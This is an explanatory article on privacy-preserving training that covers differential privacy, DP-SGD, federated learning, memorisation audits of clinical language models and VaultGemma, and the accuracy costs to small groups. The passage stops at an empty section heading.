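# Privacy-Preserving Training and Its Costs to Underrepresented Groups

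## What do differential privacy and federated learning change in training?

Privacy-preserving training methods build machine-learning models from sensitive records, such as X-rays, medical histories or typed messages, while limiting what anyone can learn about the people in them. Developers use these methods because an attacker may get a trained model to reproduce training records, or work out from its behaviour whether a particular record was in the training set. The two best-known methods are differential privacy (DP) and federated learning. DP is a mathematical guarantee, which developers usually obtain by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise. Federated learning keeps the records on phones or in hospitals and sends the model there for training.

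Training with differential privacy (DP) may reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. An underrepresented group is one with few examples in the training data, whatever its share of the population, so a model has little data from which to learn about it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that when they trained with DP, accuracy fell much further for these groups than for others. This is usually called the disparate impact of DP. Slides introducing *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, list it among the hazards of DP.

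### Ordinary training

A neural network turns an input, say a chest X-ray, into an output, say a probability of pneumonia, by way of thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. The developer picks a loss function, which scores how wrong the output is for an example with a known answer. For each example the computer then works out the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this with a small random batch B of examples at a time:

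$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} g_i$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, g_i for the gradient of example i, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, and training usually takes many epochs.

This procedure does not limit the size of a gradient. An unusual example that the model gets badly wrong can have a gradient many times larger than the others in its batch and pull the average towards its own. The final parameters may retain some trace of that example.

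### The guarantee

DP puts a limit on that trace. Let M be a randomised procedure, here the whole training run, which takes a dataset and returns a model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in E]+\delta$$

Under differential privacy, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. If both were zero, the model could learn nothing from the data. In the worst case, δ is the chance that the procedure exposes a given record, so Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, advise a δ well below one divided by the number of records.

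Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning general facts. If the training records link a drug to harm in people with kidney disease, a model trained with differential privacy may still learn the link, and an insurer could apply it to a kidney patient whose records were never in the data.

What a given ε allows is easiest to see from the attacker's side. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the $\mu$ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, consider an attacker who knows the training method and every record but one, sees the finished model, and guesses whether the last record was in the training set. With δ = 0, the attacker's rate of correct accusations is at most e^ε times the rate of false ones. If the record was as likely to be in as out, an accusation is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). For three common values of ε the ceilings come to:

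| ε | True-accusation rate divided by false-accusation rate | Chance that an accusation is right | Share of members an attacker can find at a false-accusation rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker remains substantially uncertain about whether any given person's data was used in training. At ε = 3, the attacker can be nearly certain about a few members of the training set, but an attacker who wants few false alarms will still miss most members. The ε = 8 guarantee alone rules out almost nothing.

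These ceilings hold for the leakiest procedure that could have a given ε, and the usual training algorithm leaks much less. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) took the settings of a real image-classification run with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Based on those two values alone, an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of non-members could find up to 99.95% of the training set's members. Analyzing the full algorithm lowers that limit to 61%. They also point out that ε values at different δ are not comparable. For example, a typical mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ protects better than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

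There is no agreed safe value for epsilon. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest treating values up to 1 as strong and values up to 10 as reasonable for many uses. Above 10, they consider the formal guarantee too weak to count as evidence of anonymity without further tests.

### What the guarantee covers, and how it runs out

Those tiers assume that the guarantee covers a whole person, but in many training runs it does not. The unit of privacy is whatever the definition counts as one record. It may be a single transaction or database row, as in NIST's *event-level privacy*, or an image, a stretch of text, a patient, or all of a hospital's data. In language models the unit is often a sequence with a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the same ε gives less protection with 32-token sequences than with 128-token ones.

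A differential privacy guarantee can be much weaker for all of a user's data than for a single example. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a case in which each user contributes up to 20 examples and the guarantee for one example is ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻²⁴. The resulting guarantee for all of a user's data together is ε = 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The same applies to a patient with 20 scans in a dataset that treats each scan as a record.

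Papers also use different definitions of "differ in one record." In most, one dataset is the other with a record added or removed. In some, one record is replaced with another, and for the same ε the guarantee under this replacement definition is roughly twice as strong.

Each use of the data uses up some of the privacy budget. Under the simplest rule for this, called composition, the ε values of successive computations on the same records add up, and so do the δ values. If the computations use separate sets of records, the total privacy loss is only the largest individual loss. Composition applies to every training run, including those a developer doesn't publish, so trying fifty settings on the private data and keeping the best also adds to the privacy loss. Research papers often leave this loss out, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say they did.

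Differential privacy survives post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private model alone, without going back to the private records, keeps the same guarantee. A hospital can copy the model, compress it or publish its predictions without using more of its privacy budget, and an attacker cannot weaken the guarantee by analysing the model, even with unlimited time and computing power. Further training on the same patients' records does use more of the budget.

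### DP-SGD, step by step

The standard way to train a neural network with DP is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, put into its present form. One might hope to train as usual and add noise to the finished parameters. But nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can shift those parameters over a whole run, and noise large enough for the worst case would wreck the model. DP-SGD therefore controls each step:

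1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N records enters it independently with probability q, so the batch holds about qN examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient g_i for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a fixed length S. A gradient longer than S shrinks to length S and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is. With S = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size.
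4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, with standard deviation σ = zS. The number z is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by qN and move the parameters one step in the opposite direction.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop when the budget is gone.

In one line, steps 2 to 5 are

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{qN}\left(\sum_{i\in B} g_i\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{S}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

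Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by a length of at most S, and noise proportional to S is enough to obscure a change of that size. Each example's gradient must be clipped separately. Engineers often clip the averaged gradient to stabilize ordinary training, but that limits the length of the whole step, not one example's share of it. Because the noise grows with S, the choice of S doesn't affect ε, which depends on z, q and the number of steps. It does affect learning, because a small S cuts more from large gradients and a large S adds more noise.

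The noise can be larger than the sum of the gradients it is added to. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran one experiment on images of handwritten digits, using a network of 431,000 parameters, batches of 256, S = 1 and z = 0.8. The clipped gradients in a batch sum to a length of at most 256, while the noise vector has a length of about 525 (0.8 times the square root of 431,000). Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and largely cancels out, while the gradient components that the examples share add up. Their best setting reached 97.5% accuracy.

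For step 6, the simple sum of ε values is a valid but loose bound on the privacy loss, and much of the progress since 2016 has come from tighter accounting. For 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant introduced by Abadi and colleagues gives ε ≈ 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. The improvement comes entirely from a tighter proof, since the training and the noise are the same in both cases. Long training therefore weakens the privacy guarantee less than simple addition suggests. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, with a million records, batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 1, ε is 0.59 after one epoch and 4.62 after a hundred.

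Part of this reduction in privacy loss comes from random sampling, because a record left out of most training steps leaves less evidence of its presence. Many developers shuffle the data and go through it in order, but report the ε calculated for random sampling. Ponomareva and colleagues trace this practice to the 2016 experiments and call it inaccurate because the best proven guarantees for shuffling are weaker. Published values of ε can therefore be somewhat too low.

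The accuracy lost to DP depends heavily on the amount of data and whether the model starts from scratch. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best private model trained without extra data reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 as of 2023, compared with 76.8% for the same network without DP. A model first trained without DP on a much larger image collection reached 86.7% at the same ε, in results that Gomez and colleagues reproduce.

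### One round of federated learning

Federated learning changes where the computation happens. The European Union's *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing by its data protection supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency, distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are a very large number of phones or watches, each holding one person's data. In the cross-silo setting, they are a few organisations, such as hospitals, with large datasets.

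The most widely used algorithm is federated averaging. At round t a server sends the current global model G_t to a selection of the clients. Each selected client i trains it on its own records for a few steps of ordinary SGD, ends up with a local model L_i, and sends back the difference L_i − G_t, its update. The server combines the updates and moves the global model:

$$G_{t+1}=G_t+\frac{\eta_g}{n}\sum_{i}\,(L_i-G_t)$$

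Here n is the number of participants and η_g is the server's learning rate. The next round starts from G_{t+1}, and training continues for a set number of rounds or until the model is good enough.

In federated learning, clients keep their raw records and send model updates computed from them. Someone who sees a single client's update may be able to reconstruct a fraction of that client's data, although this is hard. The European Union briefing therefore warns against treating updates or the final model as anonymous by default.

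Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without learning any individual update. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. A and B share the secret 50, A and C share 30, and B and C share 20. A sends 4 + 50 + 30 = 84, B sends 7 − 50 + 20 = −23, and C sends 1 − 30 − 20 = −49. Each message looks random on its own, but the secrets cancel when the server adds the messages, leaving the true total of 12. Real systems do this for every parameter and have to handle clients that drop out partway through. Pustozerova and Mayer warn that secure computation of this general kind has high overhead and limits how far federated learning can scale.

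Secure aggregation does not hide the total of the updates, so it hides nothing about the finished model, which may have memorised a patient's record even if the server never saw that hospital's update. Federated learning alone gives no formal privacy guarantee, even with secure aggregation. In its 2024 post *Privacy attacks in federated learning*, the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU) calls protection of the trained model "output privacy" and names DP as the most comprehensive way to get it. DP does not protect a central store of raw records from a break-in, however, so developers often combine it with federated learning.

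Federated learning with differential privacy usually applies clipping and noise per client instead of per example. The server, or the clients' own software, clips each client's whole update to length S, and noise is added to the sum. The unit of privacy is then everything a client holds. On a phone, that is one person's data. Google trained a Spanish next-word model for its Gboard keyboard this way, with ε = 8.9 per device. When the clients are hospitals, the same procedure protects each hospital as a whole. To guarantee each patient's privacy against the other hospitals and the server, each hospital can run DP-SGD on its own records before it sends anything.

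### Measuring reliability for a group

A subgroup gap is the difference in some performance measure between two groups under the same model. Four such gaps recur in research on private training:

- The accuracy gap is the difference in the share of correct predictions.
- The AUROC gap is the difference in AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).
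- The equal opportunity difference is the difference in the share of true cases that the model detects.
- The false-positive gap is the difference in the share of healthy people, or other negatives, that the model wrongly flags.

AUROC measures only how well the model ranks cases. The other three depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so two groups can have equal AUROC while a shared threshold misses far more patients in one of them. DP can also widen the gap between groups on one metric but not on another. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found that on an income-prediction dataset, DP-SGD worsened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the gap in area under the curve.

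Overall accuracy can hide all of this. In the invented example below, a model screens 10,000 people for a disease that 10% of them have, and group B makes up 2% of the people screened.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Have the disease | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Cases detected | 882 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 890 (89%) |
| Healthy people flagged | 441 (5%) | 18 (10%) | 459 (5.1%) |
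| Accuracy | 94.5% | 85.0% | 94.3% |

The overall accuracy of 94.3% is almost the same as group A's. The accuracy gap between the groups is 9.5 percentage points and the false-positive gap is 5, but the equal opportunity difference is 50. The model misses 12 of the 20 sick people in group B. Accuracy is a poor guide even within group B, because a model that declared everyone in the group healthy would score 90%, better than this one, but detect none of the sick people.

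## What can be extracted from a trained model, and how much does private training prevent?

DP reduces accuracy, which is justified only if a model trained without it leaks information that DP would protect. Researchers test for such leaks by attacking models whose training data they know. Most audits of language models and health-record models rely on extraction, membership inference or planted canaries, though attackers can also exploit explanations of a model's predictions and the updates that clients send in federated learning.

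### How auditors measure leakage

Extraction tests apply to models that generate text or other sequences. The auditor gives the model the opening of a passage from the training data, often 50 tokens, and lets it continue. The passage counts as exactly memorised if the next 50 tokens match the original. Many auditors also count near copies, in which no more than 10% of the tokens differ. This favours the attacker, since few strangers have the first half of a patient's medical note. The score is therefore a better measure of what the model retains than of what an outsider could obtain.

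In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to have a lower loss on their training examples than on new ones, so the attacker computes the model's loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training set if the loss is below some threshold. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the training set was a patient at an HIV clinic.

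Published results on membership inference are hard to compare. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, looked at four models that generate artificial electronic health records (EHRs). The developers of all four reported a membership inference test, but the tests represented patients differently and used different signals and metrics. One test discarded the order of events in each record. A score near chance is also only an average, so the same attack may still identify a few unusual patients with confidence.

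A canary is a random marker that an auditor plants in the training data. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal appended the letter A or B, chosen at random, to the end of each patient's record, and after training checked which letter the model favoured. Medical knowledge doesn't help guess the letter, so a model that has memorised nothing will be right half the time. They tested a model they had deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means certainty about the right letter, the average score was 0.97 for those patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others.

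### Telling recall from prediction

Clinical records are predictable, so a good model will often get them right without having seen them. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) use tuberculosis to illustrate the difference between prediction and memorization. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. But if the prompt mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model suggests tuberculosis because the patient had it in the training data, the model has leaked a diagnosis.

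One audit tested EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's record as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. The audit removed codes directly related to a sensitive condition from the prompt and measured how well the model still predicted that condition. When the prompt contained only basic facts such as age, AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62 for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. With the first 50 codes of the record, AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.75.

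That rise may be ordinary clinical inference. For one patient, the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of its continuations, but the prompt included a very low count of CD8 immune cells, which a doctor would also have noticed. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had a short emergency visit. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. The researchers flagged cases like this for a further check, in which they rerun the prompt with a different age. If the prediction holds for people of similar age, it probably comes from a general pattern, and if it vanishes, it probably comes from one person's record. Their membership inference attack on 10,000 patients found no statistically significant separation between members and non-members.

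An auditor can measure leakage more directly by running the same attack on a comparison group of patients whose records were not in the training data. Only the amount by which the attack does better on training patients counts as leakage.

### Audits of clinical models

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) existing language models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to help with diagnosis. The models regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information, the US legal category that covers names, dates and other identifiers. A manual review of 200 outputs found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive detail, such as family relationships.

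Much of what medical models memorise is harmless or even useful. Li and colleagues also tested Meditron, a model that its developers had trained further on clinical guidelines and medical literature. On the guidelines, the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced runs of 30 tokens in 10.5% of tests, compared with 1.2% for the general model it started from. The 70-billion-parameter version did so in 21.8%. The researchers read 800 of the smaller model's copied passages and found that 192 were the same website disclaimer and 118 gave the kind of drug information a medical model should know. Up to 87% of memorised text survived later fine-tuning on a different medical task, so a developer cannot count on new training to remove old records.

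The most alarming results come from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They continued training the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices, without removing names. They then asked it to write clinical notes, giving it increasing amounts of information about a patient. When the prompt contained public facts such as age and occupation, 4.8% of the generated text matched the patient's real notes. When it contained the details found in an appointment reminder, 95.9% of attempts produced some copied text, on average from about three different notes. When it contained part of a real note, 85.6% of the generated text was copied.

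Ronaghi and colleagues also checked whether the generated notes revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they matched patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. With public facts, results were close to chance in both groups. With appointment details, AUROC for training patients reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Across the six diagnoses, it averaged 0.22 higher for training patients than for their matches. When the notes disclosed an abortion or HIV given appointment details, the disclosure was correct at least 98% of the time.

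The experiment was designed to find an upper bound on leakage. The training set included only patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, and hospitals that remove names before training would probably leak less. Also, 36% of the memorised tokens were template text that revealed nothing, such as lists of normal findings.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found almost no leakage of this kind. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and compared it on training patients and held-out patients:

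| Test | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that disclosed a real depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| AUROC for recovering the random canary | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Same canary test, model overtrained on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

When given a long stretch of a record, the model was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate at predicting the next 100 tokens for training patients than for other patients. The near-perfect result on the overtrained model shows that the canary test can detect strong memorisation. The depression test was weaker because its prompts contained little clinical detail and the diagnosis could appear in the record after the stretch the model generated.

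Several differences between the two experiments could explain why one model leaked so much more. The notes contained names, visit dates and passages that doctors had copied from one visit to the next, while the MIMIC-IV records were de-identified codes. The model trained on notes was also far larger relative to its data, with about nine parameters per training token, compared with about one for every six tokens in the other model. Neither team tested which difference mattered most, and neither used DP.

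Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested DP on clinical text. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task for which patients' names were irrelevant. They then prompted the model with text that had come just before a name. Across repeated runs, it produced an average of 1,562 matches with names anywhere in the dataset after ordinary fine-tuning, and 327 after fine-tuning with DP at ε = 6. In a stronger attack that counted only the exact name belonging at that point, DP reduced the average from 46 to 27. DP also lowered the score for the follow-up plans slightly, from 0.719 to 0.701.

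Name matches are a noisy measure, however. The same model produced 1,940 of them before it was trained on any of the hospital's records, presumably because common names are easy to guess. DP reduced the count well below that level, so some of the drop must reflect a change in what the model writes, and Szep and colleagues noticed repetitive output from the DP models. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the plain attack recovered 13 exact names before fine-tuning, 8 after ordinary training and 13 after DP training.

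### VaultGemma

DP in fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Most of a language model's training data comes from pretraining, and the model may have memorised personal information at that stage. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch with DP-SGD. Google suggests in the model card that hospitals and banks could fine-tune it on their own data without taking on risks from the base model's training data.

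In the *VaultGemma* technical report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training with differential privacy (DP) on the same 13 trillion tokens as Google's earlier Gemma 2 model, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. They cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, joining short documents and splitting long ones. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Each of the 100,000 training steps used a random batch of about 518,000 sequences, which spreads the noise over many examples. The team estimated that, for a fixed amount of computation, DP requires a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training.

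The price was several years of progress. The benchmark scores below are percentages, and GPT-2 is a model that OpenAI released in 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (no DP) | GPT-2 1.5B (no DP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
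| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Gemma 3 also had a newer architecture and training recipe, so DP may not account for the whole gap. The largest relative loss was on factual questions, where VaultGemma scored less than a third as high as Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller loss of accuracy in longer answers. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of the claims in VaultGemma's text were accurate, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

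Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested memorisation by sampling about a million passages evenly across the training data, giving the model 50 tokens of each and comparing its next 50 with the original. They detected no exact or approximate copies. All earlier Gemma models, which were trained without DP, reproduced some of their training text in the same test.

### The re-test on repeated text

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) pointed out in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that a random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once, which language models rarely memorise even without DP. They instead tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. The opening of each passage has only one continuation in the whole collection, and they excluded internally repetitive passages.

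| Model | Exact copies | Within 10% of exact |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B (DP) | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, exact copies rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. VaultGemma therefore copied about 30% less than the models closest to it, though private training may not explain the whole difference. Gemma 2 2B has the same training recipe but twice the parameters, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data.

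Diwan and colleagues could not inspect Google's training data, so they could not confirm that any passage was in it or count how often it occurred. Some apparent copies may also have been good guesses. But in one case the model completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters that a computer derives from a file. Like a canary, such a string is practically impossible to guess.

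They also sent the model 200 open-ended queries about common first names, and in two cases confirmed on the public web that the answer contained a real person's details. They call this result uncalibrated because, without the training data, they could not show that the model had memorised either person's details.

### Why both results can be true

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The technical report states that copies of a sequence count as separate units, and that the training mixture could include one document up to seven times. How the guarantee weakens with repetition follows from the definition of DP. Let d₀ be a dataset with k copies of a text, d₁ the same dataset with one copy fewer, and so on down to d_k, which has none. Each step changes one record, so the definition applies at every step:

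$$\Pr[M(d_0)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(d_1)\in E]+\delta\le\dots\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(d_k)\in E]+\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

This property is called group privacy. The ε for all k copies together is at most k times the ε for one copy, while δ grows much faster. With VaultGemma's values the ceilings come to:

| Sequences that contain the text | ε | Largest factor by which they can raise a probability | δ |
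|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | 0.46 |

The guarantee in the first row makes copying practically impossible for text that occurs once. If a model trained without a passage would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to complete it, adding one copy to the training data can raise that chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion. Google's test used mostly text of this kind and found no copying, as the guarantee predicts.

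Five copies weaken the guarantee from ε = 2 to as much as ε = 10, but that does not explain the completed hash. The chance of guessing half a hash is so small that it remains negligible even when multiplied by 22,000, the most that ε = 10 allows, and the δ for five copies is less than one in a million. On these figures, the hash must have occurred in roughly a dozen sequences or more, where δ becomes large enough to allow the completion. That is plausible because five is only the minimum number of occurrences in the Pile, and a passage that is common there may be far more common in 13 trillion tokens, even before counting Google's repeated sampling of some documents.

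Sinha and McKenna (2025) make the same distinction in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model. If a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to supply it. The guarantee therefore gives strong protection to a phone number that appears on one obscure page but little to one that is widely published.

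Repetition only partly explains what a model memorises. In the German discharge summaries, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers trained it with a learning rate about ten times higher. They suspect the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than frequency.

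### Patients with many records

In hospital data, repetition usually means several records about the same person. The family-practice dataset of Ronaghi and colleagues averages 14 notes per patient. If a developer trained on such data with ε = 2 for each note, the bound for all of an average patient's notes together would be ε = 28. With VaultGemma's δ, the group privacy rule would give that patient no guarantee, because the δ for all 14 notes would exceed 1. An analysis of the actual noise might give a better bound.

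People with chronic illnesses visit more often and have more notes, so a per-note privacy guarantee protects them least. Doctors also copy text from one note to the next. Of the memorised passages that were both clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. A per-patient guarantee solves this, and Sinha and McKenna recommend one wherever a dataset shows clearly which data belong to whom. It requires more noise or more patients to reach the same ε.

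### Whose data leak most

DP-SGD sets the same limit on leakage for every record, but actual leakage below that limit varies from person to person. Rarity seems to be one reason. In the audit by Ronaghi and colleagues, the model revealed the least common of the six diagnoses more reliably than the most common ones. The AUROC was 0.82 for HIV, which affected 1% of the training patients, and 0.91 for abortion (8%), compared with 0.58 for depression (48%) and 0.67 for anxiety (66%). Six diagnoses are too few to establish a rule, though, and post-traumatic stress disorder (4%) had an AUROC of only 0.68. Removing names before training may not eliminate these differences, because de-identification software works better for some demographic groups than for others, as Ronaghi and colleagues note.

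Tonekaboni and colleagues studied patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appears only once in the training data. They prompted the model with the patient's age and the rare code and checked whether it revealed a sensitive condition. Two codes produced worrying results, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode. Both codes practically name the condition under test, so the result is weak evidence of memorisation. The researchers still advise more caution with small groups, including patients over 85, who make up about 5% of MIMIC. Anything the model leaks about a member of a small group is easier to trace to that person.

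Studies disagree about which languages are most vulnerable to extraction. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned one model on synthetic financial documents in seven languages. They extracted names most often in English and Spanish and significantly less often in German, Italian and Swedish, with typical differences of 2 to 4 percentage points. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, worked with 10,000 translated medical sentences in four languages and extracted the most from Italian. With 25-word prompts, they extracted more than 13,000 distinct passages in Italian, about 7,000 in Spanish and at most 2,700 in French. Their membership inference attack was most accurate in English, at 59%, and no better than chance in French.

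Mishra and colleagues used a different pretrained model for each language, so differences between the models, and not only between the languages, may explain the ranking. Neither experiment suggests that speakers of less common languages are consistently more exposed, and neither team compared languages under DP.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, 2025) propose a way to measure unequal leakage between groups and a change to DP-SGD that reduces it. They define a record's privacy risk as twice the accuracy of a membership inference attack on it, minus one, so random guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%. A group's risk is the average over its records, and the disparity is the difference between the highest and lowest group risks.

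Auditors' results depend heavily on their method of attack. Earlier auditors used one loss threshold for all records or one for each group. Yang and colleagues instead train hundreds of models on random selections of the records and set a separate threshold for each record, based on how models behave on it when trained with it and without it. On images of handwritten digits, where each digit is a group, the single-threshold method measured a disparity of 2.45 points without DP and 2.63 with it, so DP appeared to widen the gap slightly. The per-record method detected more leakage overall and showed DP narrowing the gap, from 4.92 points to 3.54.

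The remaining gap follows the gradients. Groups whose examples contribute more to the model's updates were easier to attack. The new algorithm, DP-SGD-S, therefore estimates each group's contribution at every step, adds noise to that estimate to keep it private, and lowers the clipping limit for groups that contribute more. Groups that contribute less get a higher limit. The noise on the update is large enough for the highest limit in use, so the (ε, δ) guarantee still holds for everyone. With ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the results were:

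| Dataset | Disparity: no DP | Disparity: DP-SGD | Disparity: DP-SGD-S | Accuracy: DP-SGD | Accuracy: DP-SGD-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Faces | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Law students | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Income | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9% | 84.9% |

DP-SGD reduced the disparity in risk between groups by about 30% on every dataset. DP-SGD-S reduced it further, lowering accuracy by about two percentage points on images and hardly at all on tabular data. In more than 90% of cases, the change did not raise the risk for groups that were already better protected.

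However, the method may reduce accuracy for the same groups. A group can have large gradients because the model still gets its examples wrong, and a lower clipping limit then slows the model's learning about that group. Yang and colleagues suggest that accuracy on digits dropped because information from high-contribution groups was lost. They report that DP-SGD-S neither widened nor closed the gaps in predictions left by DP-SGD. Conversely, training methods that aim for equal accuracy can make leakage less equal.

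## Why do clipping and noise cost small groups more?

DP-SGD applies the same clipping limit to every example and adds the same amount of noise at every step, whichever groups are in the batch. This still harms small groups more, because a model learns about a group from the sum of that group's gradients, and for a small group that sum may be little larger than the noise.

### One batch in numbers

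Suppose a batch of 256 examples includes three from a small class, the clipping limit is 1, the noise multiplier is 0.8, and all the gradients within a group point the same way. After clipping, the three small-class gradients add up to a vector of length at most 3, and the other 253 add up to one of length at most 253. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in any one direction, which is about a quarter of the small class's maximum and a three-hundredth of the majority's.

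Clipping also removes an advantage that rare classes have in ordinary training. Early on, the model gets a rare class wrong more often, so its gradients are longer. If a batch of 256 examples has 3 from a rare class with gradients of length 12, and the other gradients have length 3, the rare class contributes 36 of the 795 units of gradient length, or 4.5%. Clipping every gradient to length 1 reduces its share to 3 of 256, or 1.2%.

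This calculation is idealised because real gradients within a class agree only partly, so the small class's push usually falls well short of 3 and can drop below the noise. The other 253 examples come from several classes and don't share one direction either. Over 100 steps, pushes of 3 would add up to 300, while the noise would add up to only about 8. The calculation explains why a model learns a small class more slowly under DP, but it doesn't prove that the model can't learn it.

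### The digit experiment

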